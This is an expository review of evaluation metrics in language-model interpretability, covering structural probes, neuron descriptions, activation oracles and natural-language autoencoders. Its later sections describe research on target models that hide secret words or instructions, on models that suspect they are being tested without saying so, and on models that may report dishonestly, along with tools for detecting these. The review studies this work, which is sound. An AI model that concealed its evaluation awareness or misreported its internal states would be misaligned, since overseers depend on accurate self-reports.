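The baseline problem has lasted longer. The 2026 paper compares DIORA's average F1 of 55.7 with a right-branching baseline of 16.5, a lead of 39 points, but that baseline comes from the setup that counts punctuation. DIORA's score probably also benefited from a rule that moves final punctuation to the top of the tree. *Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* lists DIORA's best score as 49.6 without the rule and 56.2 with it, and 55.7 is close to the second figure. When *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free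 Grammars for Grammar Induction* rescored DIORA's best run without punctuation, DIORA got 58.9 and right-branching trees got 39.5, which halves the lead to 19 points.

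## The structural probe: two metrics, two winners

The algorithms that Dyer and colleagues examined build a tree from one number per word. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe uses a number for every pair of words and learns from a treebank how to compute it. Hewitt and Manning scored the probe by the links of the resulting tree (UUAS) and by the distances between words (DSpr, short for distance Spearman). A year later, Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained a second model with the same parameters. It beat the probe on UUAS in most languages and lost to it on DSpr in all of them.

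### From word vectors to a tree

The distance between two words in a dependency tree is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post, gives the example *The chef who went to the store was out of food*, in which *chef* and *was* are one link apart, while *store* and *was* are four links apart despite being adjacent. Joining every pair of words at distance 1 reconstructs the tree, except for the direction of its links.

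The probe tests whether a network's activations contain these distances. It works as follows:

1. Take the list of activations (the vector *h*) for each word at one layer of the network.
2. Multiply every vector by the same matrix *B*. This is the learned linear map, and its entries are the probe's only parameters.
3. For each pair of words, subtract one transformed vector from the other, square the entries of the result and add them up. The total is the predicted distance.
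4. During training, adjust *B* to bring the predicted distances closer to the treebank's. The network itself does not change.
5. For a new sentence, predict all the distances and join the words by the set of links with the smallest total, called the minimum spanning tree.

In symbols, for a sentence of *n* words:

    predicted distance(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²
    loss = (1/n²) × sum over all pairs of |tree distance − predicted distance|

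The loss includes every pair of words, whether or not a link joins them. Hewitt and Manning found that *B* could compress BERT-large's 1,024 numbers per word to 64 or 128 without losing accuracy.

The distances give neither the direction of a link nor its label. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* points out that they therefore don't distinguish *The cat chases the mouse* from *The mouse chases the cat*. Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe for depth, the number of links between a word and the root of the tree. Of two linked words, the one nearer the root is the head. The depth probe found the root in 90.1% of sentences at BERT-large's 16th layer, but Hewitt and Manning scored it separately and did not report a score for directed trees.

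Both metrics for the distance probe need only what it can output. UUAS needs an undirected tree, and DSpr needs only the distances. For each word, DSpr measures how well the predicted order of the other words, from nearest to farthest, correlates with the true order. Hewitt and Manning averaged these correlations over sentences of the same length, then over lengths from 5 to 50 words.

| Source of the distances | UUAS | DSpr |
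|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next, no network | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| Word vectors mixed by an untrained network | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo (an earlier language model), layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 |

The two metrics differ slightly on which layer of BERT-large is best, but otherwise they rank these rows the same way. The choice of metric hardly mattered as long as every model had the same training loss.

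### Perfect links, imperfect distances

A small example shows how the metrics can give different results. The gold tree for *The dog chased cats* is a chain in which *The* depends on *dog*, and *dog* and *cats* depend on *chased*. The table shows the true distances and two invented sets of predictions. The number in brackets is the pair's rank from shortest to longest, and tied pairs share a rank.

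| Pair | Gold standard | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The–dog | 1 (2) | 1.0 (1) | 1.0 (1) |
| dog–chased | 1 (2) | 1.1 (2) | 1.9 (4) |
| chased–cats | 1 (2) | 1.2 (3) | 1.2 (2) |
| The–chased | 2 (4.5) | 2.2 (5) | 1.8 (3) |
| dog–cats | 2 (4.5) | 2.4 (6) | 2.5 (5) |
| The–cats | 3 (6) | 1.5 (4) | 3.0 (6) |

Model A's three shortest distances are the three correct links, so its tree is right and its UUAS is 100%. But it puts *The* and *cats*, the most distant pair, closer together than two pairs that should be nearer. The correlation between its ranks and the gold ranks is 0.74. Model B joins *The* to *chased* instead of joining *dog* to *chased*, so its UUAS is 67%, yet its rank correlation is higher, at 0.77. Correlating each word's distances separately and averaging, as Hewitt and Manning do, gives 0.68 for A and 0.72 for B. (Neither model could reach 1 over the six pairs, because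 the gold distances have ties and the predictions don't. The best possible score without ties is 0.93.)

Model B's mistake is realistic. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* shows trees from BERT-large, some of which attach *the* to a verb. The paper concedes that a parser would never do this, but still counts the trees as a success because subjects and their verbs stay close together.

### The same parameters with a different loss

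Hall Maudslay and colleagues saw no obvious reason for a probe to need a new design when parsing research already offered well-understood ones. They kept the probe's distance function, with the same matrix *B*, but replaced its loss with that of the structured perceptron, an established type of parser. This loss is the total predicted distance along the gold tree's links minus the total for the minimum spanning tree, so it is zero when the two trees are the same.

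In the example, model A has the lower parser's loss and model B has the lower probe's loss. For model A, the gold links and the spanning tree both add up to 3.3, so the parser's loss is 0. For model B, they add up to 4.1 and 4.0, so the loss is 0.1. The probe's loss adds up the errors on all six distances, which come to 2.4 for model A and 1.8 for model B (before dividing by the squared sentence length). Training with the parser's loss therefore pushes the matrix *B* towards distances like model A's, while training with the probe's loss pushes it towards distances like model B's.

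Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained both versions on the final layer of multilingual BERT, a single model that covers 104 languages. They used treebanks for Arabic, Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Tamil and Turkish, cut the larger ones to 12,000 sentences, and tuned each version separately for each language. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of the nine languages, with a lead of 11.1 points in English. The probe had the higher DSpr in all nine, with especially large leads in Japanese and Arabic.

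Hall Maudslay and colleagues call this result "not surprising in the least", since each model did best on the metric closest to its training loss. The parser can reach a loss of zero by making linked words "near" and all other pairs "far", without ordering the far pairs. In a 20-word sentence, only 19 of the 190 pairs are linked. UUAS depends on whether the spanning tree picks out those 19. Most of the pairs that determine DSpr are among the other 171, whose distances the parser's training leaves largely unconstrained.

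To check this explanation, they discarded the predicted distances between unlinked words. They built each model's tree, counted the links between every pair of words, and computed DSpr from those counts. In the example, A's correlation over the six pairs would rise from 0.74 to 1, and B's would fall from 0.77 to 0.43, because its one wrong link changes four of the six distances. In the real data, the probe's lead disappeared, and the parser's mean score over the nine languages was 0.0006 higher.

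This is good evidence that the probe's advantage on DSpr came from distances that the parser was not trained to predict, and not from better trees. But the parser's better trees did not give it a clear lead on the recomputed DSpr either. Hall Maudslay and colleagues attribute this to the parser's remaining errors, which strongly affect the recomputed distances. A difference of 11 points in UUAS can therefore almost disappear in DSpr, even when both metrics are computed from the same trees.

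### Does BERT encode trees or distances?

The parser recovered more syntax than the probe did from the same BERT model, as measured by UUAS. Hall Maudslay and colleagues concluded that anyone who proposes a new metric has to show why it is worthwhile, and should study the metric separately from any particular model. They saw no prior reason to prefer DSpr, and tentatively recommended UUAS because it is established and well understood.

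The best reply is in Hewitt and Manning's discussion. Their reviewers had also suggested probing for heads, as a parser does, and Hewitt and Manning answered that they were testing "an extremely strict notion where all pairs of words know their syntactic distance", as a property of the whole vector space. If that is the hypothesis, DSpr is the right metric and UUAS is too lenient, since Model A gets a perfect UUAS score although its distances contradict the hypothesis. Recomputing the distances from the tree wouldn't test the hypothesis either, because any tree has well-behaved distances, however it was obtained.

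This defends DSpr as a test of the distance hypothesis but doesn't explain why distance matters to grammar. Hewitt and Manning's reason is that an English verb agrees with its subject and not with other nouns in between, and a network could get this right if the verb were closer to its subject than to those nouns. The argument has some force, but the subject and verb are at distance 1, so UUAS also measures whether the probe has linked them. The argument gives little reason to care whether two unlinked words are five or six links apart, which also affects DSpr.

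One of Hall Maudslay's reviewers raised a different objection to the parser. Its training requires the output to be a tree, so it can't show whether the trees were there "organically". Hall Maudslay and colleagues accepted the point but replied that it applies to the probe too, since the treebank's distances are the same trees in another format. The reply is fair about the training data, but the probe's loss is still a stricter test of geometry, because a low loss requires the distances themselves to be right.

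DSpr closely matches what the probe learns to output, but nothing in the 2019 paper suggests that Hewitt and Manning chose it to make the probe look good, and they reported UUAS next to it. The fit became a problem once other researchers adopted the metric without the hypothesis. In *Finding Structural Knowledge in Multimodal-BERT*, Milewski, de Lhoneux and Moens (2022) studied models that process images as well as text. They made Spearman correlation their main metric for both distance and depth, citing Hewitt and Manning's setup. But they were asking whether the models retain "structural knowledge", which is a broader question than whether distances are in the right order.

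Pal and Pawar (2024) also criticise UUAS. In *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, they compared the linear probe with several non-linear ones. The best of these raised UUAS from 66.65 to 69.71 on BERT's last layer, and from 60.10 to 60.77 on BERT-large's. They concluded that UUAS is not enough to judge a probe, partly because it doesn't penalise false links. That complaint doesn't apply to a spanning tree, which has a fixed number of links, so every false link takes the place of a correct one. They also object, correctly, that UUAS counts a link that barely made it into the tree the same as one the probe predicted clearly.

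### Undirected scoring before probes

Researchers were already ignoring the direction of links in unsupervised dependency parsing, where a program learns to link words without seeing a treebank. In 2004, Klein and Manning reported the best results of the time for this task in *Corpus-Based Induction of Syntactic Structure*. Manning later co-wrote the structural probe paper. Such a program outputs directions, but it can't learn the annotators' conventions about which word is the head.

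Schwartz, Abend and colleagues (2011), in *Neutralizing Linguistically Problematic Annotations in Unsupervised Dependency Parsing Evaluation*, showed how much these conventions matter. They changed a small set of parameters in each of three leading unsupervised parsers, including Klein and Manning's. The standard scores rose significantly, although the changes affected only constructions whose correct annotation linguists dispute. They concluded that the standard evaluation did not truly reflect an algorithm's quality.

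In a talk on this work, Schwartz and colleagues listed undirected evaluation as "a possible solution" before presenting a new measure, Neutral Edge Direction. Ignoring direction only partly solves the problem, as the phrase *arrive on Sunday* shows. Annotation schemes analyze it in two ways. Both link *on* and *Sunday*, in opposite directions, but one joins *arrive* to *on* and the other joins it to *Sunday*. A program that follows one analysis still loses a point against the other when direction is ignored.

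The same problem weakens Hewitt and Manning's linguistic argument for distance, that a distance probe avoids arbitrary decisions about heads. *Arrive* and *Sunday* are two links apart in one analysis and one in the other, so the distances the probe learns still depend on the annotators' choice. Hewitt and Manning claim only that the global structure stays "roughly the same", which is consistent with a one-link difference. But UUAS counts only pairs at distance 1, so that difference decides whether the probe gets credit for a pair.

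The unsupervised parsers in this earlier work returned directed links, so evaluators could report the score with or without direction. The distance probe alone allows only the undirected score.

### Probes with labels and directions

Later researchers extended what the probe could output. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* combined the distance and depth probes to produce directed trees. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) found that the differences between the transformed vectors of heads and their dependents tend to cluster by grammatical relation. With directed trees and relation labels, researchers can use the ordinary parsing scores. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) defines the unlabelled attachment score (UAS) as the percentage of words with the correct head, and the labelled attachment score (LAS)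 as the percentage with both the correct head and the correct label.

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank argued in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (2022) that undirected or unlabelled probes cover only part of the task. Their DepProbe learns two linear maps, one to predict distances and one to predict the label of each word's link to its head, with "root" as one of the labels. DepProbe starts from the word most likely to be the root and repeatedly attaches the nearest word not yet in the tree. Because all links point away from the root, identifying the root determines the direction of every link.

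On multilingual BERT, the distance map reached a UUAS of 78 on English development data. DepProbe, which has 127,000 adjustable parameters, averaged a UAS of 67 and an LAS of 60 on test data in 13 languages. A full parser with 183 million adjustable parameters averaged 91 and 88. The drop from 78 to 60 reflects both the stricter metric and the different languages, but the drop from 67 to 60 is on the same data and comes only from requiring correct labels.

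Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also tested whether the richer score was more useful. A full parser trained on one language works well on some other languages and badly on others, and they wanted to predict which without training all the parsers. Across language pairs, DepProbe's UAS correlated with the full parser's UAS at 0.94, and its LAS correlated with the parser's LAS at 0.97. Labels probably account for only part of this difference, because the correlation for a baseline that compares general features of the languages also rose, from 0.80 to 0.86, when the target was LAS.

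The earlier directed probe's UAS was about 3 points higher than DepProbe's when training and test data were in the same language. But it was less informative about the full parser, because its correlation with the parser's UAS was lower, at 0.91.

*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* uses one linear map for distance, label and head. Training makes the distance between two words' transformed vectors match their distance in the tree, as before. It also makes the vector from one linked word to the other point the same way for every link of the same type, and at right angles to the vectors for other types. The line the vector lies on then gives the link's label, and the vector's direction along that line shows which word is the head.

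On the Llama-2 model, the polar probe and the structural probe had about the same UUAS, but the polar probe's LAS was around 90% higher. A researcher who reported only UUAS would have missed this difference. The 90% figure favors the polar probe, though, because the structural probe was never trained to output labels or directions. The polar probe's absolute LAS is more informative. At layer 16, it was 70.2 for BERT-large, 62.9 for Llama-2 and 60.6 for Mistral.

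The study also tested whether the label information came from the model or from the probe itself. It used AUROC, where 50% is chance, to measure how well the vectors distinguished pairs of links of the same type from pairs of different types. The polar probe scored 95% on trained models and 50% on a randomly initialised one, so the information came from the model's training. The raw activations scored 80% and the structural probe's transformed vectors only 74%, so learning to output distances had evidently discarded some of the label information in the activations.

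The richer output therefore supported a stronger claim than the 2019 results could, because it showed that linear maps can recover the type and direction of many links as well as their existence. It also showed how incomplete this recovery is, since 30% to 40% of words lacked the correct head or label across the three models.

### Nearby words and familiar heads

The 2019 blog post illustrated Hewitt and Manning's argument about subjects and verbs with four sentences and left a full study to future work. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, the first large test of the argument, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) generated 80,000 sentences with controlled structures and measured how often the structural and polar probes linked the verb to its subject.

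In *The mouse by the cat moves*, the verb's subject is *mouse*, but *cat* is next to the verb. The polar probe tended to link *moves* to both nouns and produced more wrong analyses than right ones. Using BERT instead of a model that reads only from left to right reduced the problem somewhat. Adverbs between the subject and verb also lowered accuracy, even with no second noun. In sentences like *The mouse quickly and silently moves*, a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points, although the polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's.

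These failures count against the claim that distance in the vector space explains agreement, at least for the distances these probes find. They don't show that the language models misread the sentences. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training data join neighbouring words, which biases the probe. They add that the models might encode syntax in a form that no linear map can recover. On ordinary text, the probes also did much better than a baseline that uses only word order. Their accuracy depended little on how predictable a word was, which suggests that they were not just picking up common word combinations.

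Vigneaux and colleagues found a second influence when they examined why UUAS varies so much across 42 grammatical relations. Accuracy was high for fixed patterns, such as the link between a passive verb and its auxiliary, and lowest for links between whole clauses, as in *the cookies burned because I forgot them*. A relation's frequency did not explain the difference. The probe recovered the link between two loosely joined clauses, as in *I learned my lesson: don't forget to set the timer*, far less often than the link between a verb and a placeholder subject such as *there*, though the two are about equally common.

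Three properties of a relation accounted for 74% of the variation in accuracy: the average distance between the two words, the spread of those distances, and the variety of words that can serve as the head. Accuracy was lower for relations with more varied heads, even after allowing for distance. Vigneaux and colleagues read this as a limit on how abstractly the models represent grammar, since an abstract rule should apply equally well to any head. They found the same pattern in five models, but trained only one probe at each point in each model, and only on English.

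Both studies scored undirected links, as Hewitt and Manning had. Vigneaux and colleagues learned more from UUAS by splitting it up by label. They took the labels from the treebank, so researchers could have done the same in 2019 with the original structural probe's output.

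## Explanations in words of neurons and activations

Researchers can check a structural probe against an existing human-annotated treebank. Neurons have no such gold standard, because nobody knows in advance what they respond to. Researchers therefore have to judge a written description of a neuron by the neuron's own activations, and the result depends on which activations they look at.

### Naming a neuron from its strongest inputs

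*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) outlines the usual procedure for describing a neuron in a language model. A program runs a large collection of texts through the model and keeps the ones that activate the neuron most. A second language model then reads these texts and writes a short description of what they share.

The usual check, which asks people whether the description fits those same strong inputs, measures only recall. To show this, Oikarinen and colleagues treat the description as a prediction that the neuron will activate on the inputs that fit it and on no others. The raters' score is then the first of these three ratios:

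    recall    = inputs that activate the neuron and fit / inputs that activate the neuron
    precision = inputs that activate the neuron and fit / inputs that fit
    IoU       = inputs that activate the neuron and fit / inputs that do either or both

(IoU is intersection over union.) Inputs that don't activate the neuron have no effect on recall, so a description can wrongly apply to all of them at no cost. The imaginary "pets" neuron, which activates on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo, shows how the three metrics differ:

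| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| cat | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| pet | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| animal | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

"Animal" ties with the correct answer, "pet", on recall, and "dog" and "cat" tie with it on precision. Only IoU gives "pet" the highest score outright.

Some researchers test a neuron's description by having a generative model produce new inputs that match the description and checking whether they activate the neuron. This favours descriptions that are too specific. For a neuron that responds to pets, pictures generated from the word "dog" would all activate it, so "dog" would score well even though cats activate the neuron too.

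The recall check suits the naming procedure because both use only the strongest inputs. If those inputs are all pictures of dogs and cats, neither the describer nor the raters see any evidence against the label "animal". This match alone doesn't prove that anyone chose the metric for this reason. The check also requires less labeling, because raters can skip the inputs that barely activate the neuron.

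### Removing labels and adding them

Oikarinen and colleagues wrote the evaluations from 19 studies in a common notation, which they call NeuronEval. Each evaluation compares two lists with one entry per input, one for how strongly the neuron activates and one for whether the concept is present. With everything in this form, they could change the metric and keep the rest of the evaluation fixed. They put 18 metrics through two tests:

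- In the missing labels test, they take the correct labels for a neuron's concept and delete about half of them at random, which imitates a description that is too specific.
- In the extra labels test, they add labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, which imitates a description that is too general.

The score should fall both times. A metric passed if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons. This had to hold both for real neurons from vision and language models and for simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. The table gives the percentage of real neurons for which the score fell. Only the first five metrics passed.

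| Metric | Labels removed | Labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| AUPRC | 95.6 | 99.5 |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| AUROC | 95.0 | 59.2 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8 | 60.3 |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8 | 99.3 |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 |

Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. The mean activation difference is the neuron's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on inputs without it.

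Most of the failures occur because neurons activate rarely. Suppose a neuron activates on 10 of 100,000 inputs, and a description fits those 10 and 10 others. Its precision is only 0.5, but its accuracy is 99.99% because it is wrong about only 10 inputs. When the simulated neurons activated on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall passed the extra labels test. Rarity matters even more for the latents of sparse autoencoders, which are trained to activate rarely.

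The choice of inputs can also make a sound metric unreliable. In 2023, Bills and colleagues automated the description of GPT-2's neurons. To score a description, they had a language model use it to predict the neuron's activations, then correlated the predictions with the real values. To use fewer inputs, they drew half from the strongest activations and half at random. Correlation passes both tests on an ordinary random sample but fails on this one, because the large share of strong activations makes the score behave more like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why other researchers found low F1 scores for descriptions that had scored very well on Bills and colleagues' metric.

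The label changes are artificial, but replacing the random extra labels with those of a real broader category gave nearly the same results. Oikarinen and colleagues consider passing the tests necessary but not sufficient, so they also tried the metrics on neurons with a known function, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. They measured how consistently each metric scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84, and F1 and IoU at 0.81, while recall scored 0.67. Precision reached 0.80 despite failing the missing labels test, so a metric with a known bias can still be fairly good at picking the right description from a list. Cosine similarity is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation, a weakness that neither test detects.

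### What activates a neuron and what it changes

All 18 metrics measure how well a description predicts when a neuron activates. Oikarinen and colleagues deliberately leave out descriptions of the neuron's effect on the network's output. The word "pet" could predict the pets neuron's activations perfectly whether the neuron makes the network more likely to output "vet" or has no effect.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues try to describe both a unit's inputs and its outputs. Their CircuitLens method finds the input words that made a unit activate and the output words that the unit influenced, and gives both to the model that writes the description. A second method, WeightLens, reads candidate words directly from the network's weights. For the input side, it runs each candidate through the network and keeps only the words that activate the unit. The researchers had no such check for the output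 side, so they made that part of the description optional.

### Questions that the input text already answers

A verbaliser is a language model that puts another model's activations into words. Researchers run a text through a target model, insert the resulting activations into the verbaliser and ask it a question about them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines two such methods. Patchscopes inserts the activation of a single token (a word or part of a word) into a model with no special training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first trains the verbaliser on questions and answers about activations, and gives it the activations of every token in the input.

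Because verbalisers output answers, researchers had scored them on question answering. In one benchmark, the target model reads a text that mentions the United States, and the verbaliser has to name the country's currency. It gets credit if "dollar" appears anywhere in its first 20 tokens. Li and colleagues reran the benchmark with a baseline that received the input text and the question but no activations. In every case, the baseline, the verbaliser and the target were the same type of model. These are the average accuracies over six kinds of fact:

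| Method | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did worst even though it was scored more leniently. It produced one answer for each layer at which the activation could be inserted, and only one of them had to be correct. Results also varied between tasks in ways the averages don't show. On Llama 3, LIT was significantly better than the baseline at naming an athlete's sport (0.84 against 0.76) and significantly worse at naming the country a food comes from (0.45 against 0.58).

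Li and colleagues call information privileged if it can be obtained by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. The text-only baseline does as well as LIT without any privileged information, so this benchmark can't show whether LIT's answers contain any.

### Recovering the text, and whose knowledge it is

A verbaliser never receives the input text, but it might reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from that. To see whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to turn activations back into text, and gave its imperfect reconstructions, together with the questions, to an ordinary Llama 3. When the text was reconstructed from the activations of all tokens, accuracy averaged 0.64 over the six kinds of fact, the same as LIT. When it was reconstructed from the activation of only one token, the best results were better than Patchscopes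 on three kinds of fact and worse on the other three. Recovering the text is therefore enough to explain LIT's average score, but this doesn't show that LIT works this way.

Li and colleagues' other test separated what the target model had learned from what the verbaliser had learned. They trained target models on biographies of invented people, each with a country of origin, a favourite food and four other attributes, but did not train the verbalisers on them. In the first version, the attributes matched stereotypes about the names. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, but the text-only baseline was right 36% of the time without access to any of the biographies. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. When both the names and the attributes were made up, LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on all six attributes.

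Another possible explanation for the zeros is that the activations barely contained the facts. In a similar dataset with more people and fewer possible answers, a simple probe trained on the target's activations reached only 18% to 38%, depending on the attribute.

That objection doesn't apply to the reverse mismatch. Li and colleagues also trained the verbaliser, but not the target, on the made-up people, so a faithful verbaliser should have scored zero. LIT scored between 12% and 45% on the six attributes, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had ten or fewer possible values. The rest most likely came from the verbaliser's own training. Li and colleagues used models with about eight billion parameters, and they leave open whether larger ones would be more faithful.

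### Activation oracles

After Li and colleagues' criticism became public, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) introduced verbalisers with much broader training in *Activation Oracles*. They trained their oracles on about a million examples. These were questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the ones whose activations the oracle received.

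The main tests used target models that withheld information. One group gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never said it, and the word was not in the prompt either. Karvonen and colleagues also compared the oracles with methods that only prompt the target, such as making it continue a sentence that begins "The secret is". The best oracles matched or beat every competing method on three of four tasks. On the secret words, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations.

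Most of these tasks are designed so that the input text does not reveal the answer, which makes them much better evidence than the currency questions. In one exception, the secret is an instruction that appears in the prompt in encoded form, so a reader able to decode it would not need the activations. Karvonen and colleagues also tested the oracles on properties of ordinary texts, such as a news story's topic or language. In these tests they compared the oracles with untrained and narrowly trained verbalisers, but a model that read the text would have been a more demanding comparison.

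Karvonen and colleagues answered Li and colleagues by rebuilding the test with invented people and shuffled attributes. Accuracy on three open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. They argue that nobody knows how high a score is possible. The target models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so the activations may not encode this knowledge robustly. The result suggests that the oracles can convey some facts that the target learned in training and that the input lacks, though they missed most of them. Karvonen and colleagues also concede that simple prompting already works well for some practical tasks, such as detecting a model's false statements.

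Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested the published oracles on new tasks and compared them with models that read only text. Their strictest test kept the words the same while changing the target's situation. The target received either a complete maths problem or one missing a crucial measurement. Its reasoning sometimes contained the same neutral phrase in both cases, such as "No, because it's a", and the oracle received the activations for that phrase. An oracle sensitive to the target's state should have answered differently in the two cases. The oracle gave the same classification for 53 of 54 phrases and never identified what was missing.

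They also asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. After they removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version, connects this to the oracles' training, which is mostly predicting nearby words.

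The oracle did better when Jakkli and colleagues added a "pirate" vector to the target's activations. At low strength, the vector left the target's text almost unchanged. A language model that read the text did not detect the shift, but the oracle did. This is good evidence that the oracle's answers depend on more than the text.

It is less clear what such detection means. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) examined similar experiments in which models report on vectors added to their own activations. It included cases where only the prompt had pushed the model towards a concept, and four open models often reported an injection in those cases too. The models may therefore have been detecting that something was unusual, not that someone had altered their activations. The same doubt applies to the result from Jakkli and colleagues, because one of the questions they asked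 the oracle was "Is the model behaving strangely?"

Singh and colleagues also found the text-only problem in earlier claims about introspection. In the experiments behind those claims, models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well or better.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) worked with Karvonen and Nanda on both the oracles and their evaluation in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. To train the oracles, they had a language model write questions about the next part of a target model's reasoning that would be hard to answer from the text so far. Their benchmark, AObench, includes a test that presents the same words from different contexts, so any change in the oracle's answer must come from the activations. The new training raised the average AObench score from 0.244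 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

They also found that the comparison with text depends on how many activations the oracle receives. When asked why a model was about to change course, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the final token's activation and 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens. It needed about 20 tokens to match a model that read the full text, and with 50 it scored higher.

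For yes-or-no questions, they recommend a metric openly chosen to suit the oracle's output. The oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, so on a test for answers that flatter the user, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance. Its AUROC, computed from how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No", was 0.83. The oracle had picked up a signal, but someone reading only its answers would see "No" nearly every time.

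Bauer and colleagues also trained a control model with the same objective but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, but they were too unsure of the result to offer it as strong evidence. They argue that even if the control did match the oracles on every task, the oracles would still be useful for finding out what a particular activation contains, though they would be no better than the text for monitoring a model.

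### Scoring a description by rebuilding the activation

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

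    FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations)
              / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1, and always guessing the mean gives 0. The NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. FVE measures how useful the description is to the second model. Training rewards the same thing, so FVE is a good measure of training progress. But a description could get a high FVE by repeating the input text or by using a private code that only the second model can decipher.

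Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a private code, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly. Some descriptions quoted the input word for word. The researchers argue that a description can't reproduce the whole input, since it has fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer. However, a partial copy could still contain the answers to many questions about the text.

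A high FVE doesn't mean that the statements in a description are true. As FVE rose during training, the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat and the quality of the writing declined. Deleting true claims did hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added five tests with known answers, such as whether the descriptions reveal a user's occupation when the context implies it. Scores on these tests rose with training. The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the full input "would likely attain a high score on all of these tasks", and say they use the tests only to compare one NLA with another. The tests suit that purpose even without a text-only baseline.

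They also claim, more broadly, that NLAs can show when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The descriptions mentioned testing more often on real tests than in ordinary use, and tended to mention it less when the researchers made the tests more realistic. A reader of the transcripts might have noticed the same differences. Adding or subtracting a vector for "being tested" also changed the descriptions as predicted, which is stronger evidence because the prompts stayed the same.

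Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test, but they give two reasons to prefer an NLA. When asked, the model could draw new conclusions from the whole transcript, whereas the NLA sees one activation and has less to reason from. The model might also answer dishonestly. Both arguments are reasonable, but the team calls the first speculation and says only that NLAs "may" be more honest.

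In another test, AI agents had to find out why a model had been trained to misbehave. Agents with an NLA could identify the cause without access to the training data, and outperformed agents with other tools. This test measures usefulness more directly than FVE does, but it involved only one misbehaving model.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blogger, the historical period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer, giving it either the text or NLA descriptions of its own activations. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions. The NLA had therefore brought out information that Qwen could not report from the text. But the larger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the information was privileged only relative to what Qwen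 could report. An auditor with the text and a stronger model would not have needed the NLA.

Scores on every test they tracked during training improved over the first 100 steps. After that, scores fell on the tests for historical period and for revealing how Qwen had solved a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that descriptions may lose information that is useful to an auditor but contributes little to rebuilding the activation.

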